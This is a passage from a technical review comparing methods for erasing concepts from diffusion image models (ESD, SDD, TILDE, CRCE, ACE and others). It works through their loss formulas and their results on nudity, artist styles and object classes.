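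This is ESD's target with the constant η replaced by the odds q/(1 − q) that the current latent shows the concept, multiplied by an adjustable strength λ₀. At λ₀ = 1, the right scale is 99 when q is 0.99 and about 0.01 when q is 0.01. A constant η of 1 is right only when q is 0.5.

The next table compares the two formulas in the one-dimensional example, with π = 0.07 and no added noise. "Push" is how strongly each formula's extra term moves the image away from the concept.

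| Image x | p(c\|x) | Push at constant η = 1 | Push scaled by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.0003 | 2.00 | 0.0006 |

The constant scale pushes hardest on the images farthest from the unwanted concept, which need it least. Koulischer and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the guidance for a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. Near the unwanted group, q is nearly constant, so its gradient is small, but log q falls more steeply with distance.

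At λ₀ = 1, the new target also avoids the mismatch across noise levels. By Bayes' rule, p(x)(1 − p(c|x)) equals p(x) − πp(x|c). Subtracting these two terms and then adding noise gives the same density as adding noise to each term first, so the combined scores are correct at every step. They are not exact for other values of λ₀.

The sampler needs q for each noisy latent, but a diffusion model doesn't output it. Koulischer and colleagues estimate q during generation, starting from an assumed prior such as 0.01. After each step they compare the new latent with two predictions, one from the model of the unwanted concept and one from the unconditional model. They raise q if the concept model's prediction was closer and lower it otherwise. The decreases are much larger than the increases, because the concept model can be badly wrong about an unrelated image while the unconditional model is seldom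 far off. To compensate, they shrink each change to about a fifth of its size and sometimes add a slight upward bias.

They tested Dynamic Negative Guidance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, guiding an unconditional model away from a second model trained only on the unwanted class. For four classes in each dataset, they compared it with negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion. At settings strict enough to remove nearly all of the unwanted class, Dynamic Negative Guidance had the best FID and came closest to generating the other classes in equal numbers. At looser settings, when about 3% of CIFAR-10 images still showed airplanes (down from 10%), Safe Latent Diffusion had the better FID.

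The remaining classes were somewhat affected, though. Removing the digit 0 made the model draw too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s. The strength setting of around 5, well above the exact value of 1, may have contributed, as may errors in the estimate of q.

The evidence from Stable Diffusion is more limited. Koulischer and colleagues wrote five prompts that imply objects without naming them, such as a British breakfast, which usually comes with eggs. They generated images with a relevant negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and an irrelevant one ("The view of a skyline"), and measured how similar the results were to the unguided images. A selective method should change the image only in the relevant case. With the irrelevant negative prompt, similarity was on average 0.05 higher for Dynamic Negative Guidance and about 0.01 higher for ordinary negative prompting.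 But they tuned the settings separately for each prompt and didn't use a detector to check that the objects had disappeared.

They apply the formula only during generation. In principle, the formula could also replace the target in ESD's loss, since it uses the same two predictions, but training would need an estimate of q for every latent.

### Drawing from the target exactly

Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, generalise the target to p(x)(1 − p(c|x))^λ. While generating many images in parallel, their sampler trains a small classifier on them to estimate p(c|x). It weights each image to correct for errors in the guidance, and when a few weights dominate, it copies the images with high weights and drops the others. Takagi and Sugiyama proved that, under certain assumptions, a variant of this procedure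 converges to the target as the number of images grows.

Their first experiment also tests ESD's formula under controlled conditions, where they used a three-dimensional mixture of 12 Gaussians and tried to avoid three of them. In the table, "constant scale" means ε(∅) − ηδ, the same expression as ESD's target. The distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to match the correct distribution.

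| Method | Average p(c\|x) of the samples | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Constant scale, η = 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Constant scale, η = 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, λ₀ = 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, λ₀ = 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama's sampler | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| Sampler with the correct scores | 0.012 | 1.5 |

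At η = 1, the constant scale removes nearly all of the unwanted class but leaves the samples almost six times as far from the correct distribution as they were without guidance. Judged by removal alone, this result would look like a success. Dynamic Negative Guidance does much better. The 5% that remains at λ₀ = 1 comes from error in estimating q, since the exact value would leave almost none.

Takagi and Sugiyama also ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt for a café terrace under a starry sky, which doesn't name Van Gogh but often produces images in his style. Their sampler removed the style about as well as discarding the most Van Gogh-like images would, at an FID of 28. The constant scale made the style less frequent only at FIDs above 80. However, the sampler has to generate 128 images together, and both measures got worse with 64. Like other sampling methods, it leaves the weights unchanged.

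### A target for every prompt

All the densities above describe images for a single prompt or for no prompt. The ESD loss likewise sets a target only for the concept's own name. Outputs for other prompts change only because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Even if the edited model matched the target perfectly, the loss would still leave most of its behaviour undetermined.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, start from a target that covers all prompts. They look for the model that stays as close as possible to the original, averaged over prompts y, while keeping the average evidence of the concept under a cap. An energy E(x) ≥ 0 measures the evidence in an image, and the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another, measures closeness. The solution is

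p\*(x|y) = p(x|y) e^(−βE(x))/Z(y)

where p(x|y) is the original model's density for the prompt, β grows as the cap becomes stricter, and Z(y) makes the total equal 1. Images with no evidence of the concept keep their relative frequencies under every prompt.

The other targets fit the same form. For p(x)(1 − p(c|x)), the energy is −log(1 − p(c|x)), which is zero when the concept is absent and never negative. For ESD's target, the energy is log p(c|x), with β = η. It is at most zero and falls without limit as p(c|x) approaches zero, so it works as a reward. A nonnegative energy guarantees a finite total because e^(−βE) can't exceed 1.

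George and colleagues compute the energy from the average CLIP similarity between the image and a few descriptions of the concept. The energy is zero up to an average similarity of 0.22 and rises exponentially above it. They then train small added weights in the attention layers so that the model samples images in proportion to the new density. The method needs no replacement concept or example images, but it does need varied prompts (30 for each concept) and a CLIP score for every training sample, whereas ESD needs only the concept's name.

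The result was compared with ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A vision-language model checked whether the images contained the erased concept, related concepts or unrelated ones. Higher scores are better in every column, and the unedited model scored 0.89 for accuracy on its prompts.

| Concepts erased | Method | Concept removed | Related concepts kept | Other concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects | ESD-u | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
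| | ESD-x | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | TILDE | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Four people and characters | ESD-u | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| | ESD-x | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| | TILDE | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Three styles | ESD-u | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | ESD-x | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| | TILDE | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

TILDE removed more in every group and did less damage for objects and characters. For styles, ESD-u kept related concepts better but left the erased style in nearly half the images. Average FID was between 9.5 and 10.0 for all three methods.

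This comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the target density, because the two methods also differ in their prompts, training procedure, trained weights and use of CLIP. A test within TILDE is more informative. George and colleagues erased Pikachu with and without the threshold. Without it, the target penalized every image for even a slight resemblance to Pikachu, and the model kept only 0.08 of related concepts and 0.49 of others. With the threshold, it kept 0.76 and 0.88, and removal dropped only from 1.00 to 0.99.

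The threshold only helps if CLIP can recognise the concept. George and colleagues expect ambiguous concepts, and those that depend on how several elements combine, to need a better model than CLIP. Shared weights also still cause damage to related concepts, since adding prompts for those concepts to the training raised their score from 0.76 to 0.84 without weakening removal.

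## Safe self-distillation toward the unconditional prediction

Safe self-distillation diffusion (SDD) drops the negative guidance from ESD's target. It trains the model to match its prediction for a concept's name to its unconditional prediction, the one it makes for an empty prompt. Kim and colleagues prefer this target because it has no negative guidance scale to choose and because they expect it to work better for erasing several concepts at once. SDD also takes its target and training latents from different sources than ESD does, so it is not equivalent to ESD with η set to 0.

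### The loss and the training loop

For a concept c, the loss is

L(θ) = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − sg(ε_θ(x_t, t))‖²

Both predictions come from the model in training, called the student. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the optimiser treats the unconditional prediction as a constant. Without it, training could also move the unconditional prediction toward the conditional one, teaching the model to draw more of the concept when there is no prompt. In the two-dimensional example, the predictions (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5) might then meet near (0.4, 0.3), whereas SDD tries to move only the first.

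Kim and colleagues train only the cross-attention layers, as in ESD-x. They also keep a second copy of the model, the EMA teacher, whose weights slowly follow the student's.

1. Make a training latent as in ESD, at a guidance scale of 3, but with the EMA teacher.
2. Run the student on this latent twice, once with the name and once with the empty prompt.
3. Update the student once, so that its prediction for the name moves toward its unconditional prediction.
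4. Replace each of the EMA teacher's weights with 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's.

After 1,500 steps, the method discards the student and keeps the EMA teacher as the edited model. The name "teacher" is slightly misleading because this copy supplies the latents, while the student supplies its own target.

In ESD, the latents used for training show less of the concept as the edit progresses. The EMA teacher helps because it changes more slowly than the student and still generates the concept after the student has stopped, so training keeps receiving latents that need correcting. Kim and colleagues also tried longer prompts for this stage, built from standard templates for describing ImageNet classes, but the single word "nudity" worked better, perhaps because detailed prompts produce less varied images.

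The learning rate rises gradually to 1e-5 over the first 500 steps, then gradually falls. For faster training, Kim and colleagues recommend 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate with an EMA decay of 0.998.

### What a moving target changes

ESD at η = 0 also trains the prediction conditioned on the concept's name toward an unconditional prediction, but its target comes from a frozen teacher. In SDD the target can change during training. The stop-gradient blocks gradients through the unconditional prediction, but both predictions use the same weights, so training one also shifts the other.

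As a simple model, suppose that whenever the conditional prediction moves, the unconditional one moves a fraction k as far in the same direction. With a frozen target, the conditional prediction moves by −δ and stops, while the unconditional one drifts by −kδ. With SDD's target, training continues until the two predictions meet, when the conditional prediction has moved by −δ/(1 − k) and the unconditional one by −kδ/(1 − k).

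In the two-dimensional example with k = 0.5, both of SDD's predictions end at (−0.2, 0.9). This happens to be ESD's target at η = 1, even though SDD's loss contains no reversal. The frozen target leaves the conditional prediction at (0.2, 0.5) and the unconditional one at (0, 0.7).

The moving target has an advantage under classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the difference between the prediction for the name and the unconditional prediction. SDD trains that difference to zero, so the guided prediction for the name equals the unconditional prediction at any generation guidance scale. In this example, the frozen target leaves a difference of 0.5δ. Guidance at α = 7.5 then gives a prediction of (1.5, −0.8), which is 3.25δ from the original unconditional prediction, on the concept's side.

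The loss doesn't specify where the two predictions should meet, so both can drift. In this model the drift grows from 0.25δ at k = 0.2 to 4δ at k = 0.8. A real network could also drift in directions unrelated to the concept, and the loss would still be zero as long as both predictions drifted together. It would also be zero for a network whose output didn't depend on the prompt. SDD relies on a low learning rate, early stopping and the EMA teacher to prevent these failures.

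### How the student and the EMA teacher diverge

With a decay of 0.999, the original weights still make up 22% (0.999^1500) of the EMA teacher's weights after 1,500 steps. The rest is an average of the student's past weights that favours recent ones. If the student finished changing by step 300, the teacher would have made only about half of that change by step 1,000.

This fits what Kim and colleagues saw when they erased the painter Thomas Kinkade's style and then prompted both copies for a country cottage in that style. The student lost the style within 300 steps, but its images then moved far from the original picture. The EMA teacher lost most of the style at around 1,000 steps and kept the countryside. After they erased Van Gogh's style, the student produced photographs of sunflowers when prompted for "Sunflowers", while the EMA teacher still produced paintings.

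When training continued after the concept was gone, the student began to produce geometric patterns or plain backgrounds unrelated to the prompt. Kim and colleagues call this overfitting and found it mainly in the student. They chose the varying learning rate partly to limit it, and advise checking images from intermediate versions of the model because the right stopping point depends on the concept.

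These examples show that the EMA teacher is the better copy to keep at a given step, but not how much the averaging contributes. The teacher changes more slowly than the student, so at the same step it has been edited less. A fairer comparison would use an earlier student that had removed the same amount of the concept as the teacher.

*All but One* reports a similar collapse in an independent test that used SDD to erase nudity. The edit was more stable than ESD's early on, but from about step 1,000, images for nudity-related prompts collapsed into an "army" theme, and by step 2,000 the model had broken down completely. Kim and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 steps and reported no such failure in the EMA teacher. The two results are consistent if the broken images came from the student, but if they came from the EMA teacher, averaging only delays the collapse.

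The same test also measured how much SDD changes unrelated images, by comparing each edited model's images with the original model's for 1,000 random objects. The comparison used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. SDD scored 0.309 and ESD 0.231, so SDD preserved the layout of images somewhat better, although both changed it a great deal. NudeNet's average nudity score was almost the same for both (0.05 for SDD and 0.04 for ESD), compared with 0.69 for the unedited model.

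### Results for nudity

Kim and colleagues tested SDD on the same 5,000 "[country] body" images as the two ESD variants. To measure side effects on other content, they also generated images from 30,000 COCO captions, for which LPIPS should be low.

| Method | Nude images (%) | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.18 | 21.3 | – | 0.277 |
| Negative prompt | 20.44 | 14.3 | 0.195 | 0.271 |
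| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 4.30 | 13.6 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32 | 13.8 | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| SDD | 1.68 | 15.4 | 0.180 | 0.267 |

SDD removed the most nudity, by a margin far too large to be sampling error. It did slightly worse than ESD-x on all three measures of side effects. FID is a poor measure of side effects here, because every method in the table appears to improve on the unedited model's FID. In a later paper by the same team, SDD raised FID from 16.6 to 17.4 on 10,000 captions.

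The test also slightly favours SDD, because Kim and colleagues chose 1,500 steps after tracking the share of unsafe images for Japan, the United States and Germany, then used the same kind of prompt for the final comparison. More seriously, these prompts are as easy a case for SDD as for ESD-x, so the test doesn't show how well SDD handles prompts that lead to nudity without mentioning it.

### Erasing many concepts at once

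To erase several concepts, Kim and colleagues pick one at random at each training step to generate the latent, and join all the names into one prompt for the student's conditional prediction. Stable Diffusion passes a separate embedding for each token to cross-attention, so a region of the latent that shows blood can in principle respond to "blood" more than to the other words. Generating the latents from the whole list worked less well in preliminary tests.

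They argue that a reversed target is unsuited to this task because the directions for different concepts may cancel. If the direction for a joined prompt is roughly the sum of the separate directions, ESD's target becomes

ε\*(∅) − η(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

With two concepts and η = 1, if δ₂ = −δ₁, the sum is zero and the target is the unconditional prediction, which is also SDD's target. ESD would therefore lose only its extra push. The result is worse if the opposing direction is longer. If δ₂ = −2δ₁, the target becomes ε\*(∅) + δ₁, the original prediction for the first concept, and training would preserve that concept.

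Two directions cancel only if they are nearly opposite, which seems unlikely for most pairs. In a space as high-dimensional as that of the noise predictions, unrelated directions tend to be nearly perpendicular, so neither cancels the other. The directions for words such as "violence" and "blood" probably partly agree. Kim and colleagues don't report the angles, which would be easy to measure.

ESD's results on objects show no sign of cancellation. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* used ESD to erase five Imagenette classes together. A classifier's top prediction matched the erased class in 4.5% of images, down from 78%. When 25 classes were erased together, the figure fell from about 76% to 9%. Accuracy on the classes that ESD was supposed to keep also fell, from 78% to 41% in the first test and from 83% to 56% in the second. If these runs trained on one name at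 a time, they never added the directions together, and ESD can avoid cancellation by not joining the names.

In their own test, Kim and colleagues used 20 harmful concepts from the I2P paper, including hate, suicide, nudity and theft. They repeated the body prompts, then also generated five images for each I2P prompt and checked those images with Q16.

| Method | Nude images, body prompts (%) | Harmful images, I2P (%) | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
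|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.18 | 24.42 | 21.3 | – | 0.277 |
| Negative prompt | 63.78 | 9.51 | 18.0 | 0.193 | 0.266 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 56.78 | 5.19 | 21.7 | 0.438 | 0.257 |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 47.38 | 13.04 | 16.4 | 0.204 | 0.263 |
| SDD | 12.62 | 5.03 | 15.1 | 0.244 | 0.256 |

SDD clearly did best on nudity. On I2P it matched Safe Latent Diffusion, as their 0.16-point gap is within sampling error, but it changed images generated from everyday captions much less. Its CLIP score was the lowest in the table and well below the 0.269 for real COCO photographs, so the edited model followed ordinary captions less closely.

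Every method removed less nudity with 20 concepts than with one. SDD has no reversed directions to cancel, yet its share of nude images rose from 1.68% to 12.62%, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation. The long prompt may be part of the cause. CLIP's embedding of a token depends on the tokens before it, and "nudity" is ninth in the list. Training therefore changes the response to "nudity" after eight other concepts, and this change only partly carries over to a prompt like "Japan body". Training ESD on one name per step, for both the latent and the target, would show how much of its poor result comes from joining the names into one prompt.

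### Learning the concept from human judgements

A concept's name may not cover everything people object to. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) replace the name with a token learned from human judgements. They generate images of the concept with the original model and ask people to label them, or to rank sets of five when the concept has no clear boundary, as with an artist's style. They train a small network to predict these judgements from an image's CLIP embedding, then take the 50 highest-scoring images and search for a token embedding that makes the model reproduce them. SDD uses this token in place of the concept's name, both when generating latents and when computing the loss. For nudity, five people provided 650 labels within three hours.

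The 2024 version of SDD also concentrates training on the middle time steps. The next table shows its results on the body prompts. "Unsafe" is the measure from the 2023 test, and "exposed" is the share of images in which NudeNet's body-part detector found exposed parts. FID and LPIPS are for the models trained on the word.

| Method | Unsafe, word → token (%) | Exposed, word → token (%) | FID | LPIPS |
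|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.18 | 32.14 | 16.6 | – |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32 → 4.18 | 2.98 → 3.30 | 18.5 | 0.151 |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 11.30 → 2.42 | 2.00 → 1.16 | 17.0 | 0.207 |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 4.44 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.46 | 18.5 | 0.225 |
| SDD | 2.78 → 0.28 | 0.60 → 0.32 | 17.4 | 0.167 |

The token reduced the unsafe share for all four models, but it had less effect on exposed body parts and slightly increased them for ESD-x. This is probably because the labels also counted suggestive images of clothed people as nudity, so the token represents a broader concept than the word does. Much of the gain comes from the human judgements, since SDD's unsafe share was 1.74 points higher when the researchers learned its token from random images of the concept.

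For painters, the token also made SDD less likely to produce photographs instead of paintings, a side effect of the neutral target. The researchers erased Van Gogh, Leonid Afremov and Edward Hopper in turn and asked each model for paintings in the erased style. When the edit targeted the artist's name, CLIP classified an average of 25% of SDD's images as photographs, so the EMA teacher didn't fully protect the general concept of a painting. CLIP also still recognised the artist in 24% of the images. With the token, which describes the style more precisely, both figures fell to about 12%.

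In the nudity experiments, SDD trains the same layers as ESD-x but produces far fewer unsafe images. Kim and colleagues therefore speculate that the negative-guidance target limited ESD's performance and that training other layers isn't necessary. They add that negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which also use reversed guidance, struggle to remove nudity completely.

The paper's table doesn't support the first part of this explanation. ESD-u at η = 3 has a strongly reversed target but leaves only 4.44% unsafe images and slightly fewer exposed body parts than SDD. Changing the layers from ESD-x to ESD-u at the same η reduced the unsafe share by more than two thirds, and raising η from 1 to 3 in ESD-u reduced it by more than half. If a reversed target limited removal, strengthening the reversal should not have improved it. The table does show that SDD achieves similar removal with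 less change to other images, and that training cross-attention alone can be enough. But SDD also differs from ESD-x in its latents, time steps, number of steps and final averaging. Training ESD-x at η = 0 with everything else unchanged would isolate the target's effect.

The 2024 table also changes the earlier comparison of ESD's layers. The 2023 paper reported 43.30% for ESD-u at η = 3 on the body prompts, almost ten times the new figure, although both papers give the same figures for the unedited model and ESD-x. With the new figure, ESD-u beats ESD-x on these prompts as well as on I2P. A bad training run or a reporting error therefore explains the old result better than the choice of prompts does.

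### Is the empty prompt a good target?

SDD and ESD both build their targets on the unconditional prediction, but another prompt could take its place. Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *UnHype*, use a more general target:

ε\*(m) − η(ε\*(c) − ε\*(m))

Here m is a substitute concept, such as "a forest" for "a cat". If m is empty, this is ESD's target. If m is a substitute and η = 0, it is the target of concept ablation, which Kumari and colleagues developed at about the same time as SDD. Concept ablation might, for example, replace "Grumpy Cat" with "cat".

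*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* argues that erasing toward one fixed target, such as the empty prompt, does avoidable damage to related concepts. The researchers tested 25 ImageNet classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment). They erased one class at a time toward the empty prompt, generated 500 images of every class, and checked whether a classifier ranked the correct class in its top five. Erasing "English springer" removed it completely and badly damaged other dog breeds, but most classes outside the group hardly changed. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already drew unreliably and which got worse whichever class the researchers erased.

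They then erased one class from each group toward seven different targets.

- A synonym did the least damage but also removed the least.
- A broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still damaged related classes and removed some concepts less completely.
- Unrelated concepts and the empty prompt did about equally badly at preserving related classes.
- A close relative that isn't a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", preserved the other classes best in all five groups.

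The pattern also held in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The comparison may be confounded, because the paper's general objective includes a second term that keeps the model's output for the target unchanged. If these runs used that term, choosing "Clumber spaniel" as the target also directly protected a neighbouring class, whereas choosing the empty prompt would not. The experiments also took their training targets from the original model, so they are closer to ESD at η = 0 than to SDD.

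Later evidence suggests that the empty prompt's weakness depends on the editing method. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested targets with SPEED, which calculates new weights with a formula instead of training. Across nine objects, the erased object remained recognisable in 46% of images when the target was the empty prompt, and in 0.5% when it was a carefully chosen related concept. Accuracy on neighbouring objects was nearly the same, at 91.4% and 92.5%, even though SELECT's method also protects a list of neighbours. The empty prompt's main fault with SPEED was incomplete removal, while in the tests on ImageNet classes it was damage to related concepts.

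Kim and colleagues respond to the case for substitutes by arguing that many concepts have no obvious one. A spaniel can stand in for another spaniel, but it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity". *Fantastic Targets* searches automatically for a target that differs from the erased concept but is sensitive to its removal. For nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy". The resulting diffusion model showed exposed body parts in 1.53% of I2P images, compared with 2.36% for ESD, and had a better FID.

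The search still depends on the list of candidates. With a list of look-alikes from ChatGPT, such as "chapel" and "shrine" for "church", the erased objects remained among the classifier's top five predictions in 58% of images, compared with 7% for a list of ImageNet classes. Replacing a broad concept with a substitute can also erase too little of it. In the *All but One* tests on nudity, concept ablation preserved the structure of other images about twice as well as SDD, with an SSIM of 0.657, but lowered the nudity score only from 0.69 to 0.45.

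## Extra losses and time-step choices that limit damage to other concepts

ESD's loss sets a target only for prompts with the erased name, so it can reach zero even if the model gets worse at drawing everything else. A well-chosen substitute concept reduces this damage indirectly. Several later methods instead keep a target based on the concept direction, but add terms to the loss, train at selected time steps, or limit how far the weights can move.

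A common addition is a retention loss,

‖ε_θ(x_t, r, t) − ε\*(x_t, r, t)‖²

where r is a concept to keep. This loss starts at zero and grows if erasure changes the prediction for r. Somebody has to choose the concepts that r can stand for. Any others benefit only through the weights they share with the chosen ones.

### Erasing related names and keeping neighbours

*CRCE* addresses two faults in ESD. After ESD has erased "cat", the model may still draw one for "Siamese cat", and it may draw dogs badly. CRCE asks a large language model for two lists, one of other names and descriptions for the concept and one of similar but distinct concepts. The loss is then

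L_ESD + (1/M) Σ w(c′)‖ε_θ(c′) − T(c)‖² + (1/N) Σ w(r)‖ε_θ(r) − ε\*(r)‖²

Here T(c) is ESD's target for the original name. The model's prediction for each related name c′ is trained toward that same target, and its prediction for each neighbour r is trained toward the teacher's own prediction for r. The weights w range from 0.2 to 1, depending on the language model's confidence that the name belongs on its list. Every training step draws M = 5 related names and N = 3 neighbours at random.

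The researchers compared CRCE with ESD-x at η = 1 on 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. They kept some names out of training for the test, and a vision-language model judged whether each image showed the concept. The table gives the percentage of images judged to show it.

| Concepts | Method | Erased name | Unseen related names | Unseen neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Unedited | 83 | 92 | 81 |
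| | ESD-x | 3 | 40 | 70 |
| | CRCE | 1 | 26 | 80 |
| Characters | Unedited | 88 | 30 | 87 |
| | ESD-x | 3 | 8 | 71 |
| | CRCE | 0 | 7 | 80 |
| Celebrities | Unedited | 91 | 18 | 93 |
| | ESD-x | 2 | 11 | 68 |
| | CRCE | 2 | 1 | 87 |

CRCE avoids most of the damage that ESD-x does to neighbouring concepts. For objects, it also erases more of the related names than ESD-x does, although about a quarter of the images generated from those names still show the object. For characters, there was little to erase because even the unedited model rarely drew the right character from a description.

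Much of this gain depends on choosing the right names. In one variant, the researchers kept the loss but drew the extra concepts at random from a sphere around the erased one in CLIP's embedding space. This preserved 85% of neighbouring objects, slightly more than the full method, but the erased object stayed recognisable in 27% of images, compared with 3% for ESD-x, which has no extra terms. Distance in CLIP's space is a poor guide to meaning here. "Dog" lies closer to "cat" (0.42) and "pig" (0.47) than to "guide dog" (0.54). In another variant, a single fixed set of names left 9% of the erased objects and kept 72% of the neighbours, so drawing new names at each step also helps. All these variants include both added terms, so they don't show how much each term contributes.

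### Changing the concept direction instead of reversing it

ESD replaces the concept direction δ with −ηδ, which changes everything the name contributes to the picture, including its layout. *All but One* tries to alter only part of δ. Its loss, in the notation used here, is

‖γ(ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅)) − (γδ + e)‖² + λ‖ε_θ(∅) − ε\*(∅)‖²

The first term trains the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions instead of the conditional prediction alone, with a stop-gradient on the unconditional one. The second term penalizes drift in the unconditional prediction.

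The edit signal e usually comes from a prompt for the concept's replacement. The method computes this prompt's concept direction and sets all but its largest values to zero, on the theory that the extreme values carry most of the meaning. For example, replacing "bubble guns" with "guns" should add guns without the scenes of war that often accompany them.

If training succeeds, the new concept direction is δ + e/γ. With γ and the generation guidance scale both at 7.5, the guided prediction becomes

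ε\*(∅) + 7.5δ + e

whereas ESD at η = 1 gives ε\*(∅) − 7.5δ. The original pull toward the concept is still there, and e has to cancel the unwanted part of it. This should preserve the composition well, but it makes erasure depend on how well e covers the concept.

When erasing nudity, the method preserved other content better than ESD but removed less nudity. In the test on random objects, its SSIM was 0.762, compared with 0.231 for ESD. Its CLIP score on COCO captions was 0.2762, almost the same as the unedited model's 0.2765, while ESD's was 0.2619. But NudeNet's average nudity score fell from 0.69 to 0.33, compared with 0.04 for ESD.

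A method that erases less will usually damage less, so these figures alone don't show that the new loss does less damage for the same amount of erasure. The *All but One* run also took 200 steps, compared with about 1,000 for ESD. Example images from intermediate stages provide some evidence for the new loss, because ESD changed the layout before it had removed the nudity, while *All but One* kept the layout even after 450 steps. Comparing SSIM at equal nudity scores would settle the question.

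In example images, a larger penalty weight λ preserved more of the layout but removed less of the concept, and at λ = 1.5 the penalty was too strong for the erasure to work. The paper nevertheless lists λ = 5 for its main nudity experiments, which may be a misprint. Painting styles were difficult to erase individually at any setting, because the model either lost most styles together or barely changed the target style.

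With λ = 0, the edited model could remove nudity from a real picture even with an empty prompt, which the researchers saw in no other method they tested. They ran the sampler backwards to turn the picture into noise, then denoised it with the edited model. An empty prompt makes the sampler follow the unconditional prediction, so this can work only if that prediction has moved away from the concept. The penalty prevents that movement, so there is a trade-off here between protecting other images and cleaning existing ones.

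### Protecting images from edits

Most editing tools do use a prompt and guidance, and they expose a gap in ESD. A user can take a picture of Pikachu, add noise to it, and denoise it with the prompt "sunglasses". The prompt doesn't name Pikachu, so it doesn't trigger the edit that ESD made, and the character reappears wearing sunglasses. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, deal with this by training the unconditional prediction toward the concept:

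ε_θ(∅) ← ε\*(∅) + ηδ

This looks like the wrong direction, but guidance subtracts the unconditional prediction. Take a prompt p whose own prediction stays at ε\*(∅) + π. The guided prediction is then

ε\*(∅) + απ − (α − 1)ηδ

With their setting of η = 3 and a guidance scale of 7.5, this edit pushes 19.5δ away from the concept, regardless of the prompt. The teacher computes δ on latents that show the concept, so training directly enforces the push only on such latents. The same edit can therefore change a picture of Hello Kitty much less.

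The calculation fails if the prediction for p also moves. If both predictions shift by 3δ, guidance cancels most of the shift and leaves the result 3δ *closer* to the concept. ACE therefore adds a retention loss on 30 other concepts, which keeps their predictions in place while the unconditional prediction moves. This loss is meant both to make erasure work and to protect those concepts.

But holding other prompts in place also exposes them to the full push. If Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse have much in common, pushing away from one pushes away from features of the other. The last part of ACE corrects for this by subtracting the direction δ_r of a randomly chosen concept to keep:

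ε_θ(∅) ← ε\*(∅) + ηδ − η_r g δ_r

The factor g is the CLIP similarity between pictures of the erased concept and the name r, divided by the similarity between those pictures and the erased name. Suppose δ and δ_r each have a shared part and a distinctive part. If their scales are equal and g = 1, the shared part cancels, and the remaining push comes from the features that distinguish the characters.

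Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time in a test on ten cartoon characters. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the images and the character's name. It should be low for the erased character and high for the others. The edits used LEDITS++, a tool that changes an existing image according to a prompt.

| Version | Erased, generated | Others, generated | Erased, edited | Others, edited |
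|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| ESD, original code | 0.227 | 0.276 | 0.306 | 0.307 |
| ESD loss in ACE's setup | 0.171 | 0.246 | 0.301 | 0.305 |
| + unconditional target | 0.166 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.305 |
| + retention loss | 0.159 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.300 |
| + correction (full ACE) | 0.175 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.303 |

In ACE's setup, with η = 3 and a learning rate 100 times ESD's usual one, the ESD loss alone accounts for all of the removal during generation. It scores 0.171, slightly better than the full method. ACE's additions improve the preservation of other characters and the resistance to edits. As expected from the algebra, the retention loss strengthens erasure but makes other characters worse, lowering their score from 0.283 to 0.254. The correction then raises that score above its original level.

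The choice of test concepts favors ACE. According to the supplement to *ACE*, every character the paper names in its test set is among the 30 that the retention loss protects, and all ten painters in its style test are on the corresponding list. The preservation scores therefore don't show what happens to unlisted characters, whereas CRCE's test does. ACE's improvement on edits was modest with LEDITS++, where similarity to the erased character fell by 0.034, about a quarter of the fall during generation. It was much larger with MasaCtrl, an editor that changes poses, where the score fell from 0.312 to 0.196, compared with a score of 0.293 for ESD.

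ACE also reduced nudity in edited images. The researchers used an inpainting model, which redraws part of a picture, to edit 200 images of people with prompts such as "naked body" and "bikini". NudeNet found about 30 exposed body parts per 100 images before the edits, 81 after edits with the ordinary model and 40 after edits with ACE.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness built into the method. When the unconditional prediction points toward the concept, images generated without a prompt are more likely to contain it. The correction reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and the protection also shrinks as the guidance scale approaches 1.

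### Training only some of the time steps

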